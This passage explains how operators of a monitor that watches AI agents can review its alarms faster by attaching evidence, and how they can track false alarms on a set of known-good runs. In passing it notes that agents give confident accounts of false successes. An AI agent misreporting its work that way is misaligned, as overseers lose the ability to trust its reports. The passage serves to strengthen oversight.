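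Attaching evidence to an alarm can make each review faster. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses used a smartwatch aid that made alarms easier to check. Their median response time fell from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes for alarms that needed action, and from 3.6 to 1.6 minutes for those that did not. If good evidence halved the time per review, someone with time for 50 of the example monitor's alarms could read 100 and find 47 real failures instead of 24. But reviewers who see only selected evidence depend on whoever selected it. An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence, because agents also give confident accounts of false successes. The tool's response or the current state of the database is better, but reviewers should still be able to open the full record.

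Tracking false alarms on known-good work takes almost no review time. The operator keeps a set of runs whose results have passed a reliable test, adds new ones as the team changes, and regularly applies the monitor to them. Every alarm on these runs is false, so the operator can see when a new tool or model has made the monitor noisier, before reviewers lose trust in it. The set has to be fairly large, because ten alarms on 100 runs would be consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 5% to 18%. Runs that are easy to test may also be simpler than the rest of the team's work, which would make the measured rate too low. Because the set contains no failures, an operator who adjusts the monitor to do well on it could reduce recall without noticing.
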